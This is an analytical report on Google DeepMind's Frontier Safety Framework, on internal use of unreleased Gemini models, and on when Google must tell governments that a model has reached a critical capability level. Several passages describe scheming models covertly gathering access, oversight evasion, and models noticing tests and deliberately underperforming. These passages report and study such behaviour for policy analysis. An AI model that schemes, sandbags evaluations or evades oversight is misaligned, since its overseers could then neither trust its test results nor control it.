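# What Google DeepMind must disclose when a model reaches a critical capability level before release

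## Models in use inside Google before release

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that develops Gemini, a family of large AI models. Google's staff work with a new Gemini model before customers can, sometimes for months. The company has published rules for the severe risks that its strongest models may pose, called the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions, from May 2024 to version 3.1 of 17 April 2026. The framework names capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and a model can reach such a level while only employees have access to it. A framework clause about sharing information with governments bears on what Google would then disclose, as does SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 that covers risks from internal use.

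### From training run to release

A large model first acquires its base capabilities in a long foundational training run on a very large body of data. In shorter rounds of post-training, engineers then use selected examples and rewards for good answers to train it to follow instructions, write working code and refuse certain requests. Along the way they save copies, called checkpoints. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as one model if their base capabilities stem mainly from the same foundational run. One model can therefore exist in many copies, some already in use by staff while others are still in training, and a test result for an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

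Google calls the release of a model to its employees only "internal deployment". It usually then releases the model privately to a small group outside the company, such as trusted testers or selected companies, which it calls "low-risk external deployment". General release to developers and the public comes last.

The stages overlap in practice. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, its engineers were already using the model every day to debug software, move large codebases and design algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Outside the company, Google first gave access to the Fairwind programme, a group of trusted cyber defenders, and it was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access before release. Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google widened access on 13 October. The next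 model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed the same route from 28 October. By then it had worked on single tasks for several days straight in Google's internal trials, Mediasat's *Google представила Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reported, and Google gave no date for general release.

Some models are never released. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June. In July a spokesperson said the company was testing it with partners and working with the US government on testing, according to Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro y aumenta la inquietud*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google later abandoned the model. Business Standard carried the Bloomberg article as *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*.

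Other models are never meant for release. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Google planned coding models for internal use only, reportedly because training on the company's private code made them unfit for release. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命* describes a blind comparison, among 29,000 Google developers, of what seems to be one such model and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers needed 23.1% fewer exchanges with the in-house model to finish a task. Nothing in the account suggests that the model is dangerous, but it shows that employees can be a model's only users.

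### Why employee use can carry risk

Only Google's staff and people Google invites can examine a model before its general release. After that, customers, academics and rival companies test it and publish what they find.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how an internal system can differ from the product that customers get. It may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Staff and other AI systems have privileged access to it, and the company has every reason to use it for AI research, where skilled labour is scarcest. The report's gravest scenario involves a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model were used to automate research or replace safety researchers, it could gather access and computing resources without anyone noticing, and its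 work would go into later models. The report also describes a company whose AI speeds up its own research so much that it gains great power before any government knows. Both scenarios are conjecture, and the report acknowledges that there was no public evidence of how closely companies scrutinise their internal systems.

Google's internal teams, like trusted defenders outside the company, get Argon "without cyber guardrails", according to its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. There is a good reason for this, since a safeguard that refuses to write an attack also hinders an engineer who needs one to confirm a flaw. But it means that the most capable form of the model is the one used inside Google. A team of Argon agents (copies of the model that carry out long tasks by themselves) has also freed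 more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres, The Indian Express reported. AI now writes or drafts over 75% of new code at Google, if HeadTopics is right; in February 2026 the company's finance chief put the share of AI-written code at about half.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, but that some components are "getting automated" while humans remain involved. These are Google's conclusions about its own laboratory, and outsiders have no independent measurement to compare them with.

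When Carbon worked alongside Google's developers, alerts about serious rule violations fell by almost 80%, according to Mediasat, which gives no absolute number. Google presented this as an improvement, which it is, but the drop also implies that earlier use inside the company set off such alerts and that Google was counting them.

Google acknowledged in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk once a model is very good at AI research, and it extended its safety reviews to such deployments.

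### The framework's terms

A *critical capability level* (CCL) is a threshold at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A *tracked capability level* (TCL), new in version 3.1, is a lower threshold for a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. The glossary does not quantify "severe" or "significant" in deaths or dollars. Google sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each CCL. A model that crosses it may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next full assessment.

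A CCL is defined "without mitigations", so a model at a CCL is one that could contribute to severe harm if Google did nothing about it. Google may still release such a model after adding safeguards and judging the *residual risk*, the risk that remains. That judgement must rest partly on a *safety case*, a written argument that can be assessed and that aims to show the severe risks linked to the CCL are down to an acceptable level. A governance body inside Google decides whether to accept the safety case.

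The table gives one example level, in simplified wording, for each of the framework's four risk domains. "Uplift" means help beyond what a person could manage without generative AI.

| Risk domain | Example level | What places a model at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | CBRN uplift level 1 | It gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
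| Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 | It gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with added expected harm at severe scale |
| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

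Unlike the other levels in the table, the acceleration level depends on what people have already done with the model, and those people are most likely AI developers. The other levels describe what a model could do for somebody, which a laboratory test can at least approximate. Google writes that it may judge whether a model has reached the acceleration level partly from information about its own research progress, which outsiders don't have. A higher level in the same domain, ML R&D automation level 1, would apply to a model that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

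The domain also covers misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Google has set a misalignment TCL for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can get round basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

The last term, *high-risk internal deployment*, means employee use that could enable severe threat scenarios. Google's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. The rules for employee use differ by domain. If a model reaches the cyber level while only employees use it, Google's rules call for adequate protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but not for a review of deployment safeguards. Google considers background checks and access restrictions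 enough against misuse by insiders. If a model reaches a machine learning R&D level, a high-risk internal deployment needs the same review of residual risk as a release to customers. The framework therefore allows employees to use a model with severe cyber capability for ordinary work without cyber guardrails.

### Who could learn what

An outsider could learn that an unreleased model exists, that it has reached a critical capability level, or how Google is using it. Learning one of these doesn't necessarily reveal the others.

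Of the facts about an unreleased model, its existence leaks most easily. Business Standard reported that, while Google was preparing to launch Gemini 4, employees anonymously told Bloomberg that the model did worse on real work than on benchmarks, and that others at the company disputed this. Readers learned that employees had access to the model, but nothing about its capabilities in weapons or cyber attacks. Only tests that Google runs or permits can establish whether a model has reached a critical capability level. How Google uses the model may be even harder to learn, since the same copy can summarise meeting notes in one office and run training experiments in another, and only the second use would count as high-risk.

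Governments, the public and independent researchers would use this knowledge differently. A government can warn hospitals or power companies and prepare defences without making the information public. If it has access before release, it can also test a model's capabilities itself, though such tests will not show how Google's employees use the model.

The public cannot run tests or receive secrets. Journalists and voters can ask whether anyone competent is examining a model, but the answer can be hard to find out. In April 2025, Google did not directly say, when asked, whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to US or UK government evaluators (Fortune, 2025), so the public could not tell what either government knew.

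To check a statement that a model has reached the cyber critical capability level, independent researchers need the test design and results or, better, access to the model.

### Arguments over early disclosure

The simplest argument for telling someone early is that it gives defenders more time to prepare. If a model inside Google can find and exploit software flaws, rival developers' models may soon do the same. Google's staged releases follow similar reasoning by giving defenders access to the model first. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has gone further and proposed that developers share models for outside review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and perhaps later as a requirement, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Because the 30 days count back from a release date, the proposal would not cover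 earlier months of employee use or models built only for staff.

The other main argument is that Google relies on its own judgement. It designs the tests, reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A review by frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new version but found that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The people making these decisions also work for a company under heavy pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They may still judge well, but an outside reader who sees the safety case early can find a flaw in the argument while there is time to fix it.

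Disclosure also carries risks. If Google announces that a model greatly assists cyber attacks, thieves learn which weights are worth stealing, and Google expects that such models might interest well-resourced state actors. Detailed test results in biology or cyber security could also help an attacker directly. An account of how employees use a model could expose trade secrets, because it reveals where a company's research is going and how fast. The same concern already limits what Google publishes at release. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a reading of the 217-page Argon report, the blogger thezvi wanted more detail on the model's safeguards and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets.

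Disclosure could also cause alarm over tests that nobody fully trusts. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It labels its manipulation level exploratory. A company that had to announce every suspicion might also test less thoroughly.

Most of these objections apply much less to a confidential report to a government than to publication. In a pledge that Fortune described, Google and other AI companies accepted that details unfit for the public should still go to the government of a company's home country. Stix and colleagues likewise recommended "targeted transparency", in which cleared staff and relevant agencies receive documents before internal deployment begins. Uncertainty is a particularly weak reason to withhold information from governments, which regularly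 act on uncertain warnings about storms and epidemics.

Google published findings in its Argon report even though it could only phrase them as "cannot rule out". In a passage that thezvi quotes, it explained the fuller reporting by citing a need for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The report is dated October 2026, but Google's engineers were already using Argon daily by the end of September.

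## When Google tests a model and what counts as reaching a level

Google can report that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) only after testing the model and concluding that it has. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google ties its full test, the critical capability assessment, to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Before then, it relies on lighter checks and its own discretion.

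### The full assessment and the lighter checks

Google first writes scenarios for how a model could cause severe harm in each risk domain. For the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios used with Gemini 3 Pro, it drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. Its testers use such scenarios to build "early warning evaluations", which test for dangerous capabilities and measure how close a model is to a critical capability level. They try to give the model the software tools and extra computing time that a determined user would add, because without them it may fail at a task that it could manage with several attempts and a place to run code. These evaluations are the core of the critical capability assessment, and Google adds outside evaluations and other evidence where it sees fit.

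A later version of the same model needs another full assessment before external release only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To find out whether it does, Google runs "material capability change assessments" on various checkpoints, typically when a round of post-training ends. Staff look at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run short versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below a level.

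These lighter checks compare a new version with the last checkpoint that was fully assessed. A model from a new pre-training run (the long foundational run) may have no such checkpoint until its first external release, and Google doesn't explain in the framework whether an older model then serves as the baseline. In version 3.0, Google listed the end of pre-training as one possible time for capability tests, but in version 3.1 it mentions only post-training. Google may still test at the end of pre-training, but readers can't assume that it does.

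Suppose Google finishes a foundational run in January, gives a checkpoint to its engineers in March, completes post-training in May and opens the model to customers in August. It must finish the full assessment by August. Google might run it early if the check in May shows a jump in performance, but section 1.3 does not expressly require it in March, when employees start using the model. If Google cancels the August release, the assessment is never due. The same would be true of a coding model built only for staff.

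Google says that it manages risk throughout development, before and after deployment, and that its approach lets it monitor a model's capabilities over the model's whole life. It may well test most models before many employees get them, but its general promise applies only "as appropriate", so Google decides when to test. The same gap exists at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

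Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. A governance body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level. This is sensible when only a few vetted people have access, but it means a model can leave the company before Google knows which levels it has reached. Google doesn't require this decision for ordinary internal use, even if thousands of employees use the model.

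### Which reviews apply to internal use

Once Google concludes that a model has reached a level, the conditions for employee use depend on the domain and on what the employees want to do. The table lists these conditions, including those for the lower tracked capability levels (TCLs).

| Level the model has reached | Ordinary employee use | High-risk internal deployment | Security of the model's weights |
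|---|---|---|---|
| None | No further review | No further review | No added requirement |
| CBRN TCL | No review of deployment safeguards | No review of deployment safeguards | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| CBRN, cyber or manipulation CCL | No review of deployment safeguards | No review of deployment safeguards | Level 2+, or what Google judges adequate |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Periodic assessments of misalignment risk, but no approval before use | Approval of the residual risk before use | Whatever Google judges adequate |
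| Machine learning R&D acceleration level 1 | No approval before use | Approval of the residual risk before use, with a safety case | Level 3, or what Google judges adequate |
| Machine learning R&D automation level 1 | No approval before use | Approval of the residual risk before use, with a safety case | Level 4, or what Google judges adequate |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. At level 3, for instance, Google may add measures that stop any one person from accessing the model's weights on their own. The levels are recommendations, and Google can apply a lower one if it considers its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models.

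Google extended these rules to internal use gradually. Under version 2.0, as Google DeepMind (2025) described it, a corporate body had to approve the safety case before general availability. Version 3.0 extended the review to "large scale" internal deployments of models at a machine learning R&D level, and version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". A small team that uses such a model to automate research now needs approval, while a company-wide rollout for e-mail and spreadsheets does not. This makes sense because the danger depends more on the task than on the number of users, but Google decides which uses count as high-risk. Version 3.1 also makes the exemption for misuse levels more explicit. The earlier text exempted "further development" from the review of deployment safeguards, and the current text adds internal deployment.

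All the conditions in the table depend on a finding that Google may not yet have made. Google does not mention internal deployment where it states when it does the full assessment. The approval rule for high-risk internal deployments can fairly be read as implying an earlier test, because otherwise nobody would know whether to ask for approval. A careful team would probably test earlier for that reason.

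### Employees as a misuse risk

Google exempts internal use at the misuse levels because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to guard against insiders. It says further measures are unnecessary "at this stage" and that it is monitoring for future risks of this kind. It gives no figures or record of incidents to support this judgement.

Google has a reasonable case for its view. The company knows who its employees are, can log what they do and can dismiss them or call the police, whereas a customer may have signed up under a false name. Some engineers could already do great damage through the systems they maintain, so Google needs defences against rogue staff whether or not it has a dangerous model.

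These controls become weaker as more people get access. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon for specialised programming and research when Google announced it. Google has not said how many of them have access to the version without cyber guardrails. A background check at hiring cannot detect a grudge, debt or blackmail that arises later. An attacker who steals an employee's login gets that employee's access without passing any check.

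Google takes insiders more seriously when the danger is theft. For every critical misuse level it recommends Security Level 2+, which is partly meant to counter insider threats. Its examples of measures to protect the weights from theft and tampering include dedicated insider risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks and a round-the-clock search for intruders. It makes sense to guard more closely against theft, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently, while Google can cut off an employee who misuses it on Google's own systems. But an employee who wants help with an attack needs only the model's answers. Insider risk teams might notice such a person, yet Google does not make that a condition of internal use.

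The reasoning is therefore convincing for access by a small, vetted security team, but much less so for company-wide access. It looks weakest in biology, where a person might be missing only a few answers and where Google itself says that defences against some threats are hard to build.

The exemption also affects what Google would have to disclose. As long as only staff use a model that has reached a misuse level, Google doesn't have to write a safety case for it. If an official asked for one, Google could truthfully say that it doesn't exist.

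### Research levels judged from Google's own progress

In its misuse tests, Google allows for attackers who may try harder to draw out a dangerous capability than its own testers did. It sees less need for this margin in AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this work than Google does. Google says this is why it judges the research levels partly from its own progress. This is reasonable, because if a model had doubled the pace of research at Google, its managers would have better evidence of it than any benchmark could give.

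Outsiders see only what Google chooses to release. When Google made Argon generally available in October 2026, it claimed the model was helping to raise code submissions by AI agents in Antigravity, its coding platform, by more than 35% and to cut code rollbacks by nearly a third. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, it also said the Chrome browser team had used Argon to finish months of work in weeks. These figures measure software output, but the acceleration level concerns the speed of AI progress, which also depends on computing power and on which experiments succeed. A laboratory could write a third more code without improving its models any faster. Google gives neither the historical rate it would use for comparison nor a number for "substantially". To judge whether a model has reached the automation level, an outsider would have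 to know what each of Google's AI research teams does and what it costs.

Google may base even the early warning on this private information. In version 3.0, Google wrote that it might base the alert threshold for a research level on its own progress instead of test scores. Version 3.1 is broader and allows any alert threshold to draw on expert assessments and "other sources of information".

Because the acceleration level depends on past use, the high-risk work that brings a model to that level begins before Google can review it under that level. Google can then examine work already under way or hold back new projects. The stealth and situational awareness TCL could trigger an earlier review, if someone has tested the model for it.

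### Four possible findings

Google's test of a model can have one of four results: the model is below every level, it has crossed an alert threshold, Google cannot rule out that it has reached a level, or Google concludes that it has.

If the model is below every level, Google accepts its risk for further development and deployment, and the framework calls for no further review until a later version changes enough. A weak test does the most harm here because a wrong result ends the review. The testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The CBRN assessment in Google's report on Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. thezvi judged that Argon notices tests much more often than earlier models and found mixed evidence on whether this matters. Incidents and outside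 research can expose a wrong result after a public release, but Google has to find the mistake alone when only its employees use the model.

A model that has crossed an alert threshold may still be below the CCL. Google then examines how close it is, consults outside experts "as needed" and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying mitigations. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the threshold. In version 3.0, Google named additional capability assessments as a possible response in the same situation. Moving a badly placed threshold can be reasonable, but it also removes a warning that the next model might have set off. If Google tests late, it loses the main benefit of the threshold, which is time to prepare. A model that improves quickly may pass both the alert threshold and the CCL between two assessments, and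 employees may already be using it when Google finds out.

It is less clear how Google treats a finding that it "cannot rule out" a capability level. The framework uses the phrase only in its definition of the stealth and situational awareness TCL, where the doubt itself is enough to place a model at the level. frontierrisk objects that it is unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide. Google describes no separate procedure for such a result for CCLs, but it used the phrase more cautiously for Argon. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Google could not rule out that the model was "approaching" two critical levels, and it had put mitigations in place in response. Inside the company, such a finding can therefore have much the same practical effect as a conclusion that the model has reached the level.

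The difference could be large outside the company, because Google's clause on telling governments applies when Google assesses that a model "has reached" a CCL. If the test is weak, a model can stay in the uncertain category for a long time. Google might need a slow and expensive study to settle the question, such as a trial of how much the model helps untrained people, and it has less reason to pay for one once the mitigations are in place. Google could leave the question open in good faith, since treating a model as dangerous before having proof is careful.

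When Google concludes that a model has reached a CCL, the security and approval rules described above take effect. Google may wait until then to choose the specific mitigations. It sets itself no deadline for reaching a conclusion after testing, and the test results alone may not be enough to decide. The misuse levels refer to additional expected harm at severe scale, so someone has to estimate from a score what attackers would do with the model. Two competent reviewers could disagree about that estimate for weeks. Meanwhile, employees could go on using the model, which would be just as capable as after the decision.

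It is also unclear who makes the decision. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities and set up escalation procedures, but frontierrisk points out that Google does not say who decides, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a safety case counts. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. They could not establish whether Google had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. thezvi sees developers generally moving towards overall judgements, in which a company runs many tests and then decides how the results look. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants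 to appear safe.

Ninety specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, were due to leave DeepMind in September 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. They were to join the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. The transfer brings them closer to the colleagues who deal with officials and could make them more independent of the engineers whose models they judge. They could also hear later about a new checkpoint that employees have begun to use.

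## What the framework promises to tell governments

Under section 5.2 of the framework, if Google judges that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and that this poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, provided that this will help to make frontier AI safe. The section then lists what the information may include.

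The clause does not depend on release, so it covers a model that only employees use. It has several conditions, and it applies only if Google finds that a model meets all of them.

### The conditions

The clause applies only when a model "has reached" a critical capability level (CCL). It does not cover a model that has only crossed an alert threshold or reached a tracked capability level (TCL). A model at the CBRN TCL is therefore excluded, even though Google defines that level partly by a "material risk" of attacks that could do significant harm. A model at the stealth and situational awareness TCL is also excluded, even though that is the only level Google defines by a model's ability to escape human control.

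In most cases, whether notice is due depends on the word "unmitigated", which Google does not define. It could describe a model with no effective safeguards, or one whose safeguards leave more risk than Google finds acceptable. The list of information includes mitigation plans, so Google seems to have had in mind a model whose safeguards are unfinished. On that reading, notice is due after the finding but before the safeguards are complete, and the faster Google completes them, the shorter that period becomes.

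The period may never begin for a model in internal use. Google trusts its baseline controls, such as background checks, to prevent misuse by employees. It can therefore consider a model mitigated on the day it finds that the model has reached the cyber critical capability level, at least if it also thinks the weights are secure.

Google leaves "material" and "overall public safety" undefined too. "Overall" might exclude an attack that would hurt a single company. The phrase is even harder to apply to the machine learning research levels. Speeding up AI research does not itself injure anyone, but Google worries that models that do this could reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI. Most people would call that a danger to the public, but an official who relied on the clause would depend on Google reading it the same way. The words "if we assess" apply to this whole part of the sentence,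 so Google judges the level, the mitigation and the size of the risk.

When the conditions hold, Google only "aims" to share information. The framework uses firmer wording elsewhere, for example that external deployments "take place only after" a governance body accepts the remaining risk. The difference is easy to miss, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, an article on version 3.0, reports that Google "will share" information with authorities. Because Google has only stated an aim, it could keep quiet without breaking a promise and say that circumstances prevented it from sharing.

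Google does not name the "appropriate" authorities or their country. It also limits sharing to cases where it "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". A warning about a model with strong cyber capabilities might lead hospitals to patch their software, which would make patients safer but not the model. A strict reader could conclude that such a warning does not meet the condition. Google probably did not intend to exclude it, but the wording allows Google to do so.

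### What Google may share and what it leaves open

Google lists three kinds of information that it may give to an authority:

- **Model information:** characteristics of the model that bear on the risk from its critical capabilities.
- **Evaluation results:** details such as the design of the tests, the results and any checks of their robustness.
- **Mitigation plans:** what Google intends to do and how it expects this to reduce the risk.

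The evaluation results would probably be the most useful to a government. A specialist who sees how Google designed a test can judge whether it was hard enough, but could not repeat it without access to the model, which isn't on the list. The list also leaves out the number of employees who use the model, what they use it for, and any incidents so far. Google writes that the information "may include" the three listed items, so it could add these facts or leave out any of the three.

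Google makes sharing information with governments subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures, which mainly affect how the information is sent and who may read it. It also makes sharing subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", which lets it withhold information. For an unreleased model, that second condition could cover almost everything, from the model's size to the pace of the research it supports. Some of that caution is sensible, especially for biology tests, but Google does not promise to tell an authority when it has withheld something.

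The clause sets no deadline, so an authority might not hear of Google's finding until days later, or until after the model has been released. Since Google names no authority, no particular agency can expect to be notified or complain if it isn't.

Google also doesn't promise any record showing that it gave notice. It reviews the framework at least once a year, including whether it has followed its own rules, and its governance bodies then review that assessment. This process might reveal a missed notice, but Google doesn't promise to publish the result. frontierrisk found a similar gap in Google's treatment of outside experts, since the company doesn't specify when it would involve them, what role they would play or what information they would receive.

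The framework does not commit Google to telling the public anything before release. After the passage on governments, Google adds that it "may also consider" disclosing information to other external organisations, which could include rival developers or research institutes, to promote shared learning and coordinated work on risks. In a separate passage on risk assessment, Google writes that it may engage governments "where appropriate" to inform its development and deployment practices. It can do this without a model reaching a CCL, but it has no duty to do so.

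### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Version 1.0 of the framework, published in May 2024, had no notification clause. Under "Future work", Google wrote that it was exploring internal policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model met evaluation thresholds, which meant passing a set of early warning tests. Google wanted a model to pass these tests while it was still at least three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms), away from a critical capability level. An alert at that point would have given the recipients months to prepare. Google was also considering whether, in some cases, to share its mitigation plans and the outcomes once the mitigations were in place. The "stakeholder bodies" might not have been governments, although the heading of the passage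 mentions "external authorities".

In version 2.0 of the framework, released in February 2025, Google now aimed to share three kinds of information with government authorities. This clause applied only once a model had reached a critical capability level and the risk was unmitigated and material, whereas the earlier trigger was an early warning. Google also dropped the outcomes of mitigation from the list, so a government might learn what Google planned to do about a model but not whether it worked. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the Google DeepMind post that announced version 2.0, repeated the promise as an example of working "collaboratively with partners across society".

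Google changed only a few words of the clause in version 3.0, of September 2025. "Information" became "relevant information", which gives the company more say over what it shares. The purpose changed from facilitating "the development of safe AI" to "safety of frontier AI", which is slightly wider because safety can also depend on how people use and secure a finished model.

The new definitions of the critical capability levels (CCLs) in version 3.0 probably affected notification more than the new wording did. In version 2.0, a model reached the cyber uplift level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by an order of magnitude or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. The first machine learning research level gave the example of AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Google removed both numbers in version 3.0. An outsider could have used them to argue that a model was at a CCL.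 Without those numbers, an outsider would have to dispute Google's estimate of "expected harm" or its idea of a substantial acceleration. Google also removed a separate level for models that could make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper. A model with only that ability would have been at a CCL under version 2.0 but might not be at one today.

The clause in version 3.1 differs only in the spelling of "organizations", and Google mentions no change to disclosures in its list of updates. Even so, the clause now covers less. Version 2.0 placed a model with enough stealth and situational awareness to raise doubts about human control at a CCL called instrumental reasoning level 1. Version 3.0 kept this CCL as an illustration. In version 3.1, Google gave almost the same definition to a TCL, and TCLs do not trigger notice. The change usefully tightened Google's internal rules,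 which now require it to assess the risk of such a model periodically and approve high-risk internal uses, but governments lost a case in which Google might have notified them. Google does not say whether it intended this. According to frontierrisk, version 3.1 was the only version that Google published without a press release.

### The Seoul commitment

A few days after publishing version 1.0, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. As Fortune reported, the signatories pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety measures. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share those details, as appropriate, with trusted actors, including their home governments (in Google's case, the US government).

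Under the Seoul commitment, details too sensitive to publish should still go to the government, whereas section 5.2 treats sensitivity as a reason to limit what even the government receives. The Seoul commitment also doesn't depend on an unmitigated risk, so if Google keeps a cyber finding from the public for security reasons, the commitment gives it a reason to inform Washington even when it is satisfied with its safeguards.

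The pledge is also voluntary, sets no deadline and concerns a company's safety measures in general, so a company could meet it without giving notice about any particular model. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves much to the company's discretion. Google DeepMind praised the commitments in its post on version 2.0, shortly after repeating the notification promise, but did not explain how the two are related. Fortune wrote that Google may have broken a Seoul pledge by saying nothing about government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

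### Five invented models

Suppose that Google has five models, all of them in use by employees only. The table shows how section 5.2 would apply to each.

| Invented model | Does section 5.2 call for notice? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| It has crossed the cyber alert threshold | No | It has not reached a CCL |
| It has reached the cyber CCL, and 30 vetted security engineers have access | Almost certainly not | Google can treat the risk as mitigated |
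| It has reached the machine learning R&D acceleration CCL, and Google has accepted a safety case | No | Google has judged the remaining risk acceptable |
| Google cannot rule out that it has reached the CBRN CCL | Not on a literal reading | Google has not found that it "has reached" the level |
| It has reached the CBRN CCL, and its weights are badly protected | Yes, if Google thinks the risk material and sharing useful | It can meet every condition |

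Gemini 3.1 Pro is a real example of a model at the alert threshold. It had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and mitigations remained active, according to the analysis in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google disclosed this publicly in its own *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), although section 5.2 did not call for notice to anyone. If the model had stayed inside the company, that section would have given no government a reason to expect the news. Under the idea that Google floated in version 1.0, reaching the threshold would have been the time to send an alert.

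The 30 engineers use their model to look for flaws in Google's own software. Google has protected the weights at the recommended level, and its rules call for no other safeguards during internal use, so it can fairly describe the risk as mitigated. The limit on access matters little to that conclusion. If Google opened the model to every engineer in the company, it could still rely on its view that baseline controls address the risk from insiders, and it still would not have to give notice. Under the clause, it also makes no difference that a rival's model may soon have the same abilities with weaker protection.

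For the research model, whether Google owes notice can change over time. The acceleration level depends on past use, so employees were already doing research with the model before Google made its finding. If Google then needs three weeks to write and review a safety case for further high-risk work, notice might be due during those weeks. Once the governance body accepts the safety case, it has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and Google can hardly call the same risk unmitigated. Under the clause, Google then has no reason to send a government the safety case, even though that document would be the most informative about the danger.

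A CBRN model might answer difficult laboratory questions well while Google's experts disagree about whether it would help someone with few resources build a weapon. If Google gave it the same safeguards as a model at the CCL and postponed the study that could settle the matter, the clause, read literally, would not apply for as long as the doubt lasted. This is a realistic possibility, since thezvi noted that Google could not rule out various thresholds in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The framework does not forbid Google from notifying a government about a doubtful case, and a cautious company would do so.

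Only the model with badly protected weights clearly calls for notice. If Google discovered a copy on a server that too many people could reach, it would aim to inform an authority of its choice while engineers repaired the problem. But if they secured the weights in four days, while the notice was still with the legal department, the risk would no longer be unmitigated, and Google does not say whether it would send the notice anyway. Version 2.0 of the framework also provided for putting deployment or further development on hold if Google lacked adequate mitigations. Google removed that sentence in version 3.0, though it still bars external release until a governance body accepts the risk.

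### Whether the trigger is too narrow

The best argument for a narrow trigger is that a wider one would produce too many warnings. Alert thresholds are designed to trigger early. If every developer notified governments each time a model crossed one, officials would read many reports about models that turned out to be harmless, and might pay less attention to one that mattered. Google wrote in version 2.0 that it had chosen its CCLs conservatively and that it was "not clear" how far they would translate into real harm. On that view, even a model at a CCL could be a false alarm, so it makes sense to save notices for risks that call for action.

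Open wording also gives Google useful flexibility. The right agency for a biological danger is probably not the right one for a cyber danger, and agencies change. The US AI Safety Institute, which existed when Google first wrote the clause, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A fixed deadline could force Google to send a result before its experts had finished checking it.

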